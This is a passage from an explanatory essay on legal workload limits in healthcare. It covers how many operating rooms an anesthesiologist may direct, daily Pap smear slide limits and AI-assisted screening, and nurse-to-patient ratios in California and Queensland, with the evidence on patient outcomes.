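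Selection could also make the effect look smaller than it is. Kheterpal told the University of Michigan that anesthesiologists have long thought directing four rooms was possible but best kept for situations they consider safe. If they do reserve it for easier cases, and the records only partly show which cases are easy, the true effect could be larger than 14 percent. Kheterpal accepts that other researchers need to replicate the finding.

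Every case in the study's comparison had an anesthesiologist directing it, so the results can't show whether a nurse anesthetist working alone would have done better or worse. If the difference is real, though, it is evidence against the view that the directing anesthesiologist is a formality, because reducing that person's attention would make no difference if it contributed nothing.

An average also leaves out timing. Two patients could each have an anesthesiologist who covered 3.5 operations on average, but only one of them might have been waking up while a patient next door was being anesthetized. Burns and colleagues did not test whether the harm was concentrated at times when two patients needed the anesthesiologist at once. If it was, hospitals might prevent much of it by staggering the schedule, without hiring anyone. If the harm came from fewer visits during the long middle of an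 operation, staggering would do little.

An older British pilot study, *Towards National Surgical Surveillance in the UK*, found no consistent relationship between a hospital's number of consultant anaesthetists and deaths after surgery (odds ratio 1.00, interval 0.94 to 1.07). But a hospital's total staffing is a poor guide to how many rooms each anaesthetist covers, so this result is only weak evidence against the American one.

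A hospital would struggle to detect a difference of this size in its own results. By a standard calculation, it would need about 17,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 5.06 to 5.75 percent. The 24 rooms in Philadelphia handled fewer than 16,000 cases in a year, so that hospital would need more than two years of cases, split evenly between light and heavy coverage. If managers move from two rooms to four and see no more complications, that is therefore weak evidence that the change was safe. Dexter, Hindman and colleagues (2024) write in *Patient and Operational Factors Do Not Substantively Affect the Annual Departmental Quality* that teamwork in operating rooms probably affects patients, but that nobody has shown a direct association, partly because the samples would have to be so large.

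### How to prove that someone was in the room

Medicare relies mainly on the anesthesiologist's own word. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the physician alone documents in the patient's record that all seven conditions were met, including presence at induction and emergence. When the agency that ran Medicare issued the rule in 1998, it said that it did not want to burden anesthesiologists with paperwork, but that an auditor had to be able to tell that the physician was involved enough to earn the fee.

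John Donegan, a nurse anesthetist, challenged this kind of record in court. He worked from 2006 to 2012 at Menorah Medical Center in Kansas, where his employer, Anesthesia Associates of Kansas City, billed government health programmes at the medical direction rate 97.4 percent of the time. The company staffed up to eleven rooms with at least three anesthesiologists. Donegan sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf anyone who knowingly submits false bills to it. He said the anesthesiologists were "virtually never present" when patients emerged from anesthesia. The government declined to join the suit. Donegan died during the case, and his estate continued it.

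The company's form had four lines for the anesthesiologist to initial: present at induction, monitoring at frequent intervals, immediately available, and present for emergence. According to Kays, the company billed for medical direction based solely on those initials. Its head of anesthesia at the hospital testified that in 70 percent of the cases where she certified her presence at emergence, she did not see the patient until they had left the operating room.

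She was following company policy. In 2001 the company had defined emergence to include time in the recovery room, and Medicare had never defined it. Experts for both sides agreed that, medically, waking from anesthesia is gradual and can continue there, but Donegan's experts said the payment rule meant something else. One of them cited a Medicare contractor that defined emergence as ending when the recovery staff took over.

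The definition of emergence strongly affects how many rooms one person can direct. At Menorah, patients generally reached the recovery room ten to twenty minutes after surgery ended. If emergence ends when the patient arrives there, the anesthesiologist has to get back to the operating room before the patient leaves it, perhaps while another patient is going under. If emergence continues in the recovery room, the anesthesiologist can visit several patients there, one after another, when time allows. The broader definition removes one of the main conflicts that Epstein and Dexter counted, without adding staff.

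The company won on appeal. *United States Ex Rel. Donegan v. Anesthesia Associates of Kansas City, PC* (Loken, 2016) held that the rule was ambiguous, that the company's reading was objectively reasonable, and that the government had never warned it otherwise. The company therefore had not *knowingly* submitted false claims, even if a court might later read the rule differently. The ruling did not decide what "emergence" means.

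That reasoning is weaker today. In a 2023 case against the grocery chain SuperValu, the US Supreme Court held that liability under the Act depends on what defendants believed, not on what a reasonable person might have believed. The Kansas City company might still have won, since it adopted its definition about a decade before Donegan sued, but the court would have had to ask whether the company believed its definition was correct.

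Donegan's lawyers also argued more narrowly that removing the breathing tube is one of the most demanding parts of anesthesia, and that the anesthesiologists should have been there for it. The tube is removed at a specific time and place, so a visit to the recovery room would not be enough under this reading. Kays acknowledged that the lawyers had found significant evidence that the anesthesiologists were almost never present for the removal. But the lawyers had not included this argument in their complaint, and both courts refused to consider it.

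The paperwork did not settle the case either. Of about 13,000 claims, 724 had no initials for emergence on the copy sent to the billing office. Nurse anesthetists sent that copy when the patient reached recovery, so an anesthesiologist who visited later could initial only the copy in the hospital's file. In a sample of 50, the hospital's copy had the initials in 19 cases. Loken treated the missing initials in the other 31 as negligence at most. Even complete initials would have revealed little about the dispute, because the anesthesiologists and Donegan meant different things by "emergence".

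Clock times are harder to reinterpret than initials. If one anesthesiologist certifies two inductions in different rooms in the same minute, at least one entry needs explaining. The explanation may be innocent, because colleagues cover for one another. When several anesthesiologists share a case, Noridian, a Medicare contractor, has one of them submit the claim, provided the records name them all. An auditor would need those names as well as the times.

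Other cases about absent clinicians have involved more definite claims. HHS OIG's *National Providers in Healthcare and Medstream Anesthesia Hawaii Agreed to Pay $254,000* reports that two anesthesia companies disclosed their own conduct and paid $254,203.55 over allegations that they had billed for anesthesia time when no provider was present. In Texas, hospitals and doctors agreed to pay $15 million over heart surgeons who often ran two operating rooms at once. The Justice Department alleged that the surgeons had sometimes falsely certified that they were present for the "entire" operation. "Entire" leaves much less room for interpretation than "emergence", because nobody can be present for the whole of two overlapping operations.

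## The daily limit on Pap smear slides

The US limits each person to 100 Pap smear slides in 24 hours, counted across all employers. Medicare limits how many operations an anesthesiologist can oversee at once, but not the total per day.

A Pap smear is a sample of cells from the cervix on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist, or screener, searches the slide under a microscope for cells that are cancerous or could become so. An adequate slide holds at least about 5,000 cells, of which only a few may be abnormal. Screeners pass suspicious slides to a pathologist, but a screener's negative result is usually final. Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* that 73 percent of about half a million cases at a large Dallas laboratory were each reviewed by only one person.

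### Cheap tests and missed cancers

In November 1987 Walt Bogdanich reported in the Wall Street Journal on laboratories that paid screeners by the slide. IRE, an association of investigative journalists, summarises the newspaper's findings as incompetence in "laboratory sweatshops", with about one in four cancers undetected. The Pulitzer Prizes honoured the series the next year. A Washington television station had also investigated laboratory errors in 1987. Its programme showed how people wrongly came to believe they were free of cancer, according to the Peabody Awards' *Deadly Mistakes*.

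Low prices left little room for careful work. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests*, laboratories had used the smear as a loss leader to attract other business from doctors, and some charged as little as $1. If a screener earned $12 an hour, $1 would pay for five minutes of screening and leave nothing for the stain, the slide or the pathologist. Neither the patient nor her doctor could tell whether a negative result came from a careful reading or a hasty one, and a missed lesion might go unnoticed for years.

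Some missed cancers were not the screener's fault, since the doctor may not have collected any abnormal cells. *The Papanicolaou Test for Cervical Cancer Detection* (1989), a medical journal article, found no evidence that the test had completely eradicated the disease anywhere. Congress could still address haste, and it passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) on October 31, 1988, according to CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare and regulates laboratories. Detailed regulations followed in 1992.

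### An individual limit, reset every six months

The 100 slides, spread over at least eight hours, are the outer limit. The rule text quoted by ASCT (2012), a society of cytotechnologists, also requires the laboratory's technical supervisor to set each screener's own maximum based on performance and reassess it at least every six months. So a screener who starts missing abnormalities should get a lower limit, even if colleagues keep theirs.

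The supervisor judges performance partly by comparing the screener's results with the pathologist's on slides that both have seen. This comparison misses abnormal slides the screener called negative, so laboratories must also re-examine at least 10 percent of each screener's negative cases. Under the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026), a pathologist, a supervisor or a screener with three years' experience re-examines these cases.

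Ten percent is a small sample for judging one person. Suppose a screener examines 12,000 slides in six months, and 60 of them show serious abnormalities, roughly the proportion that the Dallas laboratory reported. If the screener misses a fifth of the 60, then 12 dangerous slides are among the negatives, and a random tenth will contain about one. There is a 28 percent chance that it will contain none, which would make the screener's record look perfect. A colleague who misses half as many as the first screener has a 47 percent chance of at least one miss in the sample, so the supervisor could easily lower the wrong person's limit.

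Milder abnormalities are more common, so the sample reveals more about those, and rechecks aimed at high-risk patients should find more than random ones. Even so, the pathologists Renshaw and Elsheikh, whose argument appears in CAP Today's *Imaging systems, workload limits, and screening accuracy*, consider the CLIA checks insufficient for judging screening quality in practice. They suggest, among other things, slipping slides with known abnormalities into routine work. A supervisor who planted 60 of these would learn far more about a screener's miss rate from them than from the one or two serious misses in the sample.

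The limit also depends on honest records. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), screeners must document the hours they spend examining slides in each 24-hour period, and the laboratory must record how many slides they examine. But a laboratory can't tell how many slides a screener has already read elsewhere that day, so New York law requires screeners to tell each employer about any earlier work that day and how much they did. According to New York Senate bill text (2024), a screener who breaks the state's rules faces a civil penalty of at most $500, much of which a person with two jobs could earn back in a few extra shifts.

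### How a maximum becomes a target

Elsheikh (2015) describes how some laboratories avoid the federal ban on using the maximum as a performance target. They encourage screeners to meet productivity "expectations", which they don't call quotas or targets. These expectations are not usually considered illegal, because the laboratory sets them for each individual and does not require a minimum number of slides a day.

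A laboratory can get the same result without setting any expectations. If it receives 1,000 slides a day and employs ten screeners with individual limits of 100, each of them has to reach the limit every day or a backlog builds up. This staffing level turns the limit into a target. A prohibition on targets is hard to enforce in this case, because an inspector would have to object to the number of people hired.

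The limit still matters when one of the ten screeners is ill. The other nine can't legally take on the extra work, so the laboratory must send slides elsewhere, bring in another screener or make patients wait. By contrast, a pharmacist whose colleague was ill would have more prescriptions to check.

### When machines choose where to look

The limit became harder to interpret once machines started doing part of the search. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ThinPrep Imaging System in 2003 and FocalPoint GS in 2008, according to *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*. ThinPrep's imager picks out 22 small areas of a slide, called fields of view, and FocalPoint picks out ten. The screener looks at all of them and must examine the whole slide if any looks abnormal. Otherwise, the screener can report the case as negative without looking at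 the rest of the slide.

Regulators count a review of selected fields as half a slide because it takes less work than a full manual review, which counts as one. If a full review follows the review of selected fields, the two together count as one and a half. A pathologist told CAP Today that the full review adds a whole slide to the count even if the screener does it at the same microscope.

The number of patients a screener may cover in a day depends on the share of imaged slides whose fields lead to a full review. If that share is *f*, each patient counts as 0.5 + *f* slides on average, and the daily maximum is 100 ÷ (0.5 + *f*) patients.

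| Share of imaged slides given a full review | Patients per day at the federal limit | Average minutes per patient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 2.4 |
| 3% | 188 | 2.5 |
| 15% | 153 | 3.1 |
| 20% | 142 | 3.4 |
| All | 66 | 7.2 |

If no slides get a full review, the limit allows twice as many patients as before. At 2.4 minutes each, a ThinPrep screener has at most six and a half seconds per field, and less in practice, because the screener must also read the patient's history and enter the result in that time. When researchers timed screeners at work, almost every case that needed only the selected fields took longer than 2.4 minutes. Screeners spent about 60 percent of that time on tasks away from the microscope.

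The count also affects how a hurried screener treats a doubtful cell. Each full review uses up the allowance for two more patients. A screener who cuts full reviews from 20 percent of slides to 3 percent by letting borderline cells pass can cover a third more patients within the limit. Elsheikh notes that some laboratories in published studies had full-review rates that low.

### What happened above 100 slides a day

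Nobody in the trials behind the FDA's limits screened slides at the highest daily rates. Elsheikh explains that the researchers measured hourly rates and multiplied them to get an eight-hour figure, without accounting for breaks, fatigue or time at the computer. The trials included only 9,000 to 12,000 cases each and did not take place in routine laboratory conditions.

Renshaw and colleagues later reviewed the studies that compared ThinPrep imaging with manual screening. They counted every slide as one, whether or not it got a full review. Below 60 slides a day, workload made no difference to accuracy. Between 60 and 103, screeners consistently found more high-grade lesions, the abnormalities most likely to turn into cancer, with the imager than without it. Above 103, the advantage disappeared. The exact boundaries deserve little weight, since laboratories that screen faster may differ in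 other ways.

Two experiments dealt with that problem by having the same people work at different speeds. Elsheikh and colleagues tested three screeners with the ThinPrep imager, and Levi and colleagues tested three with FocalPoint. The screeners differed in experience and normal pace. Over several weeks they raised their output in three phases, and the researchers told them there was no minimum.

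The results were similar for both machines. As workloads rose above 100 slides a day, screeners spent less time on each field, did fewer full reviews and reported fewer abnormal cases. They also missed a larger share of the abnormal cases. All these changes were statistically significant. Six people are a small sample, but the result is more convincing because the faster phases came later, when practice should have helped the screeners.

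The ThinPrep experiment also gives a clue about why the screeners missed more. Screeners use a category called ASC-US for cells that look odd but may be harmless. Laboratories often test these patients for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancers. At higher workloads, the screeners put fewer cases in this category, and a larger share of those cases tested positive for HPV. This suggests that they were reporting only the more obvious cases.

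Earlier studies had found that in most missed cases, at least one of the fields the machine selected contained abnormal cells. The screener had either overlooked the cells or judged them normal, so better selection of fields would not have prevented these errors.

### The recommendation of 70

In September 2011 a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology (2012) recommended that a laboratory's average workload for machine-assisted Pap tests should not exceed 70 slides a day by the official count. If 20 percent of slides get a full review, that limit works out to 100 patients a day, with the 20 full reviews counted as one and a half slides each and the other 80 as half a slide each. The federal limit would allow 142 patients with the same share of full reviews.

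The task force tried to prevent laboratories from meeting the lower number by skipping full reviews. It recommended a full review for at least 15 percent of imaged slides, or twice the laboratory's rate of abnormal results if that is higher. It also limited screening to seven hours of an eight-hour shift, with compulsory breaks. Screening 100 patients in seven hours allows an average of 4.2 minutes per patient.

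The 70 is an average for the laboratory, so a fast, accurate screener could still do more. This flexibility is sensible because people vary so much, but it would let a laboratory offset one overworked screener with several slow ones. Elsheikh worked on the recommendations and both experiments, so he was not a neutral judge of the evidence, though several professional societies endorsed the recommendations. Birdsong (2012), in *Statement before the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee on Workload Recommendations*, told federal advisers that one of the main pathology societies supported them. Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, told the same meeting that almost any lower limit would be an improvement, but changing the numbers alone was not enough.

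The federal limit is still 100.

### AI images count as half a slide

In February 2024 the FDA cleared Hologic's Genius system, which replaces the microscope for most cases. It photographs the whole slide, and an AI algorithm picks out suspicious cells and displays them in a gallery. The algorithm doesn't rank the pictures, so the screener must look at all of them. The screener can also move around the rest of the slide image.

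Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), the company's instructions for US laboratories, counts each digital review as half a slide, for a maximum of 200 a day. Older imagers require a full manual review when a field is abnormal, but with Genius the screener goes back to the glass slide only if the diagnosis is uncertain. A clearly abnormal case can therefore still count as half a slide, which lets a screener cover more patients under the same daily limit. In one of Hologic's examples, a screener reviews 186 patients in a day, six of them on glass as well, and the total counts as 99 slides.

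Hologic's evidence on accuracy comes from 1,994 slides at four US laboratories, each with three teams of a screener and a pathologist. The teams read their slides by ordinary microscope, then with the ThinPrep imager, then with Genius, at least two weeks apart. Judged against a panel's diagnoses, they caught 74.0 percent of high-grade lesions and cancers by microscope and 81.5 percent with Genius, while their false alarm rate rose from 2.8 to 5.2 percent. But at one laboratory, the teams caught fewer abnormalities with Genius than by microscope.

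The comparison favours AI assistance, but it doesn't show that someone can read 200 cases a day equally well. About 36 percent of the study's slides were abnormal, compared with about 5 percent in Dallas before it adopted Genius, and people miss a larger share of abnormalities when they are rare. The teams also always used Genius last, after they had seen the slides twice.

Hologic measured the twelve screeners' review times. The medians ranged from 46 to 148 seconds, and all but one were below the 144 seconds that 200 cases a day would allow. Slower screeners were no better at finding abnormal cases, although the slowest caught 98 percent of them and the fastest caught 92 percent. The slowest also wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the normal slides, compared with about 6 percent for the fastest.

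Hologic concludes that review time did not affect performance, but the screeners in its study each chose their own pace. The experiments by Elsheikh and Levi tested what happens when the same person speeds up, which is the relevant question for a laboratory that raises its workload. Hologic's screeners were also not reading full time, so the study provides little evidence about performance in the last hour of a long day.

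### Fewer screeners in Dallas

The Dallas laboratory adopted Genius in August 2024. Weatherhead and colleagues, one of whom works for Hologic, compared the eighteen months before July 2024 with the eight months after adoption.

| Daily average | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed by screeners | 748 | 758 |
| Screeners at work | 10.4 | 8.1 |
| Cases per screener | 74.5 | 94.7 |
| Cases per pathologist | 24.5 | 47.3 |

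The laboratory did the same work with about a fifth fewer screeners. One screener went from 61 cases a day to 122. If the screener read all 122 digitally, they would count as 61 slides, well below the federal limit and below the 70 that the task force recommended for older machines. The laboratory's records didn't show which cases screeners read digitally, so the true count could be higher.

The results show no sign that screeners began to overlook more. The share of cases reported as ASC-US or worse rose from 4.9 to 6.4 percent, whereas in the earlier experiments it fell as people sped up. But this share doesn't measure how many abnormal cases the screeners missed, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out a change in the patients. The rise may also include more false alarms, as in Hologic's trial.

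The pathologists' workload grew faster than the screeners', and the limit does little to restrain it because slides that a screener has already examined don't count towards a pathologist's 100. As screeners get faster and flag more cases, the pathologist who makes the final diagnosis can end up with too little time.

### New York gives up its lower limit

New York's limit used to be stricter than the federal one. State law set a default of 80 Pap slides a day, or six minutes each, though a laboratory director could approve up to 96 for an experienced and accurate screener. A bill listed as the New York Assembly's *A 9235* (2024), which became law on December 13, 2024, removed the 80-slide default from the statute and required only that the state's rules be at least as strict as federal ones.

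The state health department kept the limit of 80 in its own standards, but in August 2026 it proposed raising it to 100. The director would no longer approve higher workloads, since nobody could exceed the new limit. The change is slight for a screener who already had permission for 96, but everyone else could examine a quarter more slides without first having to show good performance, though the laboratory would still have to set individual limits. The proposal makes clear that the full 100 requires eight hours spent examining slides, so someone who gets only seven hours could do 87.

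Federal regulators may also revise the wider rules. In July 2026 they asked for comments on updating CLIA, including how it should treat AI. The detailed summary in Discoveries in Health Policy's *CMS RFI* (2026) mentions no question about the slide limit. CAP Today's *In support of remote cytology workflows* (2026) reports, however, that CMS has been stricter about where people work, and since March 2026 has no longer allowed them to review digital cytology slides away from the main certified laboratory. ASCP (2026), a pathology society, disputes CMS's reading of the law. Remote review could help a laboratory share out a surge of work, but it would also make it easier for one person to read slides for several laboratories in a day, and such work is already hard to track.

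### What HPV testing does to the workload

HPV testing can reduce the number of slides far more than any change in the limit. A machine can test for the virus without anyone looking at cells. Laboratories that use the HPV test first may need to examine smears only from patients who test positive. If 10 percent of 10,000 patients test positive, the laboratory has 1,000 slides to read instead of 10,000. At 100 slides a day, one screener could read them in 10 days instead of 100.

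Many US patients still get both tests, and Weatherhead and colleagues describe cytology as integral to screening. The Dallas laboratory's daily volume hardly changed between 2023 and early 2025, but a large laboratory can gain work while others lose it.

The slides that remain after an HPV test are also more likely to contain abnormal cells. This should make screeners less likely to miss them, but each slide takes longer to assess. The counting rule partly allows for the extra time when laboratories use the older imagers. If half the slides need a full review, the average patient counts as one slide and the daily maximum falls to 100 patients. With Genius, a difficult case that the screener resolves on the screen still counts as half a slide, however long it takes.

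## Limits on patients per nurse

A nurse on an ordinary medical or surgical ward in a California hospital may care for at most five patients at a time. Unlike a screener, who only examines slides, a nurse watches patients and also gives drugs, dresses wounds and helps people out of bed. Adding nurses therefore increases both care and watching, so if patients then do better, it is hard to tell which of the two helped.

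Watching patients is still a large part of a nurse's job. Aiken, Clarke and colleagues, in *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction* (2002), describe registered nurses as an around-the-clock surveillance system that catches patients who are getting worse. The usual measure of this surveillance is *failure to rescue*, the share of patients with a treatable complication, such as pneumonia or sepsis, who die. A nurse who checks on a patient every hour may notice a fever and falling blood pressure while antibiotics can still work, but a nurse with too many patients may notice three hours later. The patient could also die because the doctor came late, so the measure reflects more than surveillance.

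### California's limits

California passed its law in 1999 but left the numbers to the state health department. For medical and surgical wards, interest groups proposed limits of three to ten patients per nurse, and hospital groups favoured ten. The regulation, *R-37-01* (2003), took effect in January 2004 and sets a different limit for each kind of unit.

| Unit | Most patients per nurse |
|---|---|
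| Intensive care | 2 |
| Active labour | 2 |
| Recovery from anesthesia | 2 |
| Emergency department | 4 (2 if critically ill, 1 for critical trauma) |
| Children's ward | 4 |
| Step-down unit, between intensive and ordinary care | 4, then 3 from 2008 |
| Heart monitoring | 5, then 4 from 2008 |
| Medical or surgical ward | 6, then 5 from 2005 |
| Psychiatric unit | 6 |

Governor Schwarzenegger's administration suspended the cut in the limit from six patients per nurse to five in November 2004, and a court overturned the suspension four months later, according to the California HealthCare Foundation's *Assessing the Impact of California's Nurse Staffing Ratios on Hospitals*.

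The limits apply at all times, and hospitals may not average them over a ward or a shift. If five nurses have 25 patients between them and one goes to lunch, the other four would have more than six each, so the hospital has to bring in someone to cover. Hospitals sued over this requirement and lost. The Los Angeles Times' *Hospital Staffing Law Is Upheld* reports that the judge held the ratios would be meaningless if they did not apply "at all times". Managers count towards the ratio only while they are caring for patients themselves. A hospital can't escape a limit by renaming the ward.

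The rule still lets licensed vocational nurses, who have less training than registered nurses, make up as many as half the nurses on most wards. Like Medicare's cap on anesthesiologists, the limit applies at any one moment, not over a whole day. If two of a nurse's five patients go home and two new ones arrive, the nurse has cared for seven people that shift and handled two discharges and two admissions on top of the usual work.

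At first, the state could ask a hospital for a plan to correct a violation but could not fine it. Fines became mandatory by law in 2020. The California Department of Public Health's *Notice of New Penalties for Violating Nurse to Patient Staffing Ratios* (2020) lists them as $15,000 for a first violation and $30,000 for each later one. Since January 2026, each day of understaffing has counted as a separate violation, and according to the department's *Senate Bill (SB) 596* (2026), one understaffed night shift that runs past midnight counts as two. A week of violations can now cost a hospital with a clean record $195,000. The hospital avoids a fine only if the shortage was unpredictable and uncontrollable, and if it acted promptly and exhausted its on-call list and the help of its charge nurse, who runs the shift.

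Setting a limit doesn't guarantee that hospitals will meet it. South Korea requires two nurses for every five patients, a fairly low standard internationally, but only 63 percent of its larger hospitals complied in 2013, according to *Association between the bed-to-nurse ratio and 30-day post-discharge mortality*.

Oregon, British Columbia and the Australian state of Queensland have also adopted limits. Queensland's took effect in July 2016 in 27 public hospitals. *RN4CAST Australia* (Aiken, McHugh and colleagues, 2021) describes an average of one nurse to four patients on medical and surgical wards by day, and one to seven at night. A ward with 28 patients therefore needs seven nurses by day and four at night, whereas California would require six day and night. Because Queensland uses an average, one nurse there can have six patients while a colleague has two.

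### Do patients die less often?

In the best-known study, Aiken, Clarke and colleagues surveyed 10,184 nurses at 168 Pennsylvania hospitals about how many patients they had on their last shift, and linked each hospital's average to the records of 232,342 surgical patients. Two percent of the patients died within 30 days. For each extra patient per nurse, the odds of death were 7 percent higher (95 percent interval 3 to 12), and so were the odds of failure to rescue (death after a complication). Because the increase compounds, the odds of death would be about 31 percent higher at a hospital with eight patients per nurse than at one with four. The researchers estimated this as five more deaths per thousand patients.

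Hospitals with more nurses may also have better equipment, better managers or healthier patients. Each additional patient per nurse was associated with 14 percent higher odds of death before any adjustment, 9 percent after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, and 7 percent after they also adjusted for hospital size, teaching and technology. These adjustments halved the figure, so adjusting for differences they could not measure might reduce it further. The researchers acknowledged that only data over time could rule out that poor outcomes led to low staffing, rather than the reverse. They also found no staffing level at which the risk suddenly rose, so the study gives no particular reason to prefer a limit of five to four or six.

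*Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared the 27 Queensland hospitals under the new limits with 28 others, before the change and two years after it. The odds of death fell by 11 percent in the hospitals with limits and rose by 7 percent in the others, though that rise could be chance. The odds in the hospitals with limits were therefore about 17 percent lower than if they had followed the same trend as the rest. Readmissions rose only in the comparison hospitals, and stays shortened more in the hospitals with limits.

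This is better evidence than a comparison at one moment, but the state did not choose the 27 hospitals at random, and something else may have improved in them. McHugh and colleagues estimate that the odds of death fall by 7 percent when each nurse has one fewer patient. At that rate, a 17 percent fall would require a cut of about two and a half patients per nurse, far more than the average cut of one that followed California's law. This gives some reason to suspect that other improvements contributed, but the 7 percent estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 1 to 14 percent. Fewer than a third of the nurses answered the later survey, and only 36 of the 55 hospitals had reliable staffing figures. Queensland Health, which had introduced the limits, helped pay for the research.

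Before the limits, nearly one nurse in three in the Queensland surveys said there were too few staff to detect early signs of deterioration. In the hospitals with limits, a cut of one patient per nurse was associated with 13 percent lower odds of a nurse reporting too little time to detect changes in patients. These answers are the opinions of nurses who knew about the new limits, but they fit the idea that some of the benefit came from closer watching.

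California's results are less encouraging. In *The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes*, Cook, Gaynor and colleagues (2010) grouped 294 hospitals by how many patients each nurse had before the law took effect. Only hospitals above the limit had to hire more nurses, and some were far above it. If more nurses save lives, failure to rescue should have fallen most in those hospitals.

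| Patients per nurse, 2000–2002 | Patients per nurse, 2005–2006 | Failure to rescue, 2000–2002 | Failure to rescue, 2005–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.06 | 4.71 | 17.7% | 15.5% |
| 5.43 | 4.27 | 17.1% | 13.9% |
| 4.57 | 3.90 | 16.8% | 12.9% |
| 3.44 | 3.45 | 16.0% | 12.7% |

It fell least in the first group, by 2.2 percentage points, and by 3.3 points in the hospitals whose staffing did not change. Cook and colleagues then used each hospital's distance from the limit in 2000 to predict how much its staffing would change. This separates changes forced by the law from improvements the hospital chose to make. The estimated effect of one more or one fewer patient per nurse was close to zero. The journal version, *The effect of a hospital nurse staffing mandate on patient health outcomes* (2012), came to the same conclusion.

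The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. The California estimate has a margin of error of about one percentage point either way. The Pennsylvania figure, a 7 percent rise in the odds of death, also adds about one point if 17 percent of patients with complications die. The California study is therefore evidence against a large effect, but its estimate is barely precise enough to distinguish the Pennsylvania figure from no effect.

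### Why the designs disagree

Cook and colleagues point out that comparisons between hospitals can overstate or understate how much nurses help patients. They can overstate it because well-run hospitals tend to have more nurses and more of everything else, and understate it because hospitals put more nurses where patients are sickest. Following the same hospitals over time removes the differences that stay constant, but a hospital may hire nurses in the same year that it buys new monitors or starts to admit sicker patients.

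The California study has a different weakness. Its staffing figures come from hospitals' financial reports, which include hours nurses spend on administration and training and can't show whether a nurse was free when a patient deteriorated. *The Labor Market Effects of California's Minimum Nurse Staffing Law* (2013) found that the reported ratios improved substantially, while two national surveys showed no increase in the number of registered nurses in California hospitals or the hours they worked. If part of the improvement came from moving nurses between units or recording their hours differently, patients would have gained little from that part. Another study, described in Becker's ASC's *Study*, attributes an extra half-hour of nursing per patient per day to the law, so it is unclear how much of the change was real.

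More nurses may also help only where hospitals have other support in place. For example, a nurse who notices sepsis at 3 a.m. still needs a doctor who will answer the phone. Cook and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why well-staffed hospitals had better results even though hiring more nurses did not, by itself, seem to improve results.

The studies that agree with the Pennsylvania result are not all independent of one another. In the review *Are hospital nurse staffing practices associated with postoperative cardiac events and death*, nine of 13 studies found a significant link between registered-nurse staffing and failure to rescue, but Aiken was an author of at least five of the nine. *The association between nurse staffing and hospital outcomes in injured patients* found no significant link between registered-nurse hours and death. Overall, the evidence suggests that very heavy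 patient loads probably cause deaths, but it is uncertain how many lives a given legal limit saves.

### Closed beds and vanishing support staff

A hospital that can't find enough nurses can comply with a limit by admitting fewer patients. California's 1999 law also covered stand-alone psychiatric hospitals, but the state set no limits for them until June 1, 2026. Each nurse in the 35 affected hospitals may now have at most six adult patients or five under 18, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *California's psych nurse ratio fallout prompts a new state inspection unit*.

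*California Enacts Mandatory Nurse-to-Patient Staffing Ratios for Acute Psychiatric Hospitals* (Watkins and Stone, 2026) reports that the hospital association put the cost of compliance at more than $145 million. According to the association, hospitals hired over 1,000 nurses before the deadline, but four counties lost an average of 15 percent of their psychiatric beds in the first week. Becker's *'The need has not magically decreased'* reports that John Muir Health temporarily closed 21 beds, ten of them for children under 12.

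The association opposes the rule, and closures in the first week don't show how many beds will stay closed once new nurses finish their training. But its objection does point to a gap in the research, because studies of deaths in hospital count only people who got a bed. A child who spends two days in an emergency department because the psychiatric ward is shut doesn't appear in the ward's results, so a limit can improve those results and still leave some people worse off. The Queensland study also excluded psychiatric patients.

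Nurses' unions reply that general hospitals in California have worked under limits for more than twenty years. McHugh and colleagues calculate that in Queensland, shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice what the extra nurses cost. Whether a US hospital would save as much depends on how it is paid, since one that charges by the day loses income when patients leave sooner.

The association also argues that sleeping patients need fewer nurses. Queensland allows more patients per nurse at night and still got good results, although nobody has tested its night limit separately from its day limit. California rejected lower night staffing for psychiatric hospitals.

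Support staff are a harder problem, because the limit counts only nurses. In an eight-hour shift, a nurse with six patients has 80 minutes for each, and a nurse with five has 96. If the hospital pays for the extra nurse by dismissing aides, and the nurse must then spend 20 minutes washing and feeding each patient, only 76 minutes are left for nursing. Unions warned of this when the first limits came in. Six weeks after the psychiatric limits began, *Rebids, resignations and reshuffling*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, reported nurses saying that they were taking on such tasks as technician and counsellor posts shrank. The California Nurses Association wants the final rules to protect those posts. Studies of the earlier limits give some evidence that hospitals did not replace registered nurses with less qualified ones, but Cook and colleagues could not examine whether hospitals cut aides.

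Fixed limits also don't account for differences between patients. *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes*, a study of 183,085 patients in eight Catalan hospitals, compared the nursing hours available with the hours each patient needed. Patients needed 4.5 hours a day on average and got 2.6. Those who got more than 90 percent of the hours they needed had a 59 percent lower risk of death, but that difference is too large to credit to nursing alone. Sicker patients need more hours, so the same staffing meets a smaller share of their needs. A limit of five patients per nurse provides 4.8 nursing hours per patient per day, which is enough for the average patient in the study but not for one who needs eight.

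California treats its limits on patients per nurse as minimum staffing levels. Each hospital must also score its patients' needs and add staff accordingly, and a committee that includes bedside nurses must review the scoring every year. An inspector can check the limits in a few minutes by counting nurses and patients, but would find it much harder to prove that a hospital had scored its patients' needs too low.

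### The nursing home rule

In 2024, the federal government adopted a minimum staffing rule for nursing homes, set in nursing hours per resident instead of patients per nurse. Federal courts in Texas and Iowa struck down the main requirements in 2025. Congress then blocked their enforcement and the regulator repealed them, so homes never had to meet them.

A nursing home could have provided most of the required 3.48 hours per resident in the daytime and had far fewer staff at night. California's hospital limits don't allow that because they apply at all times.

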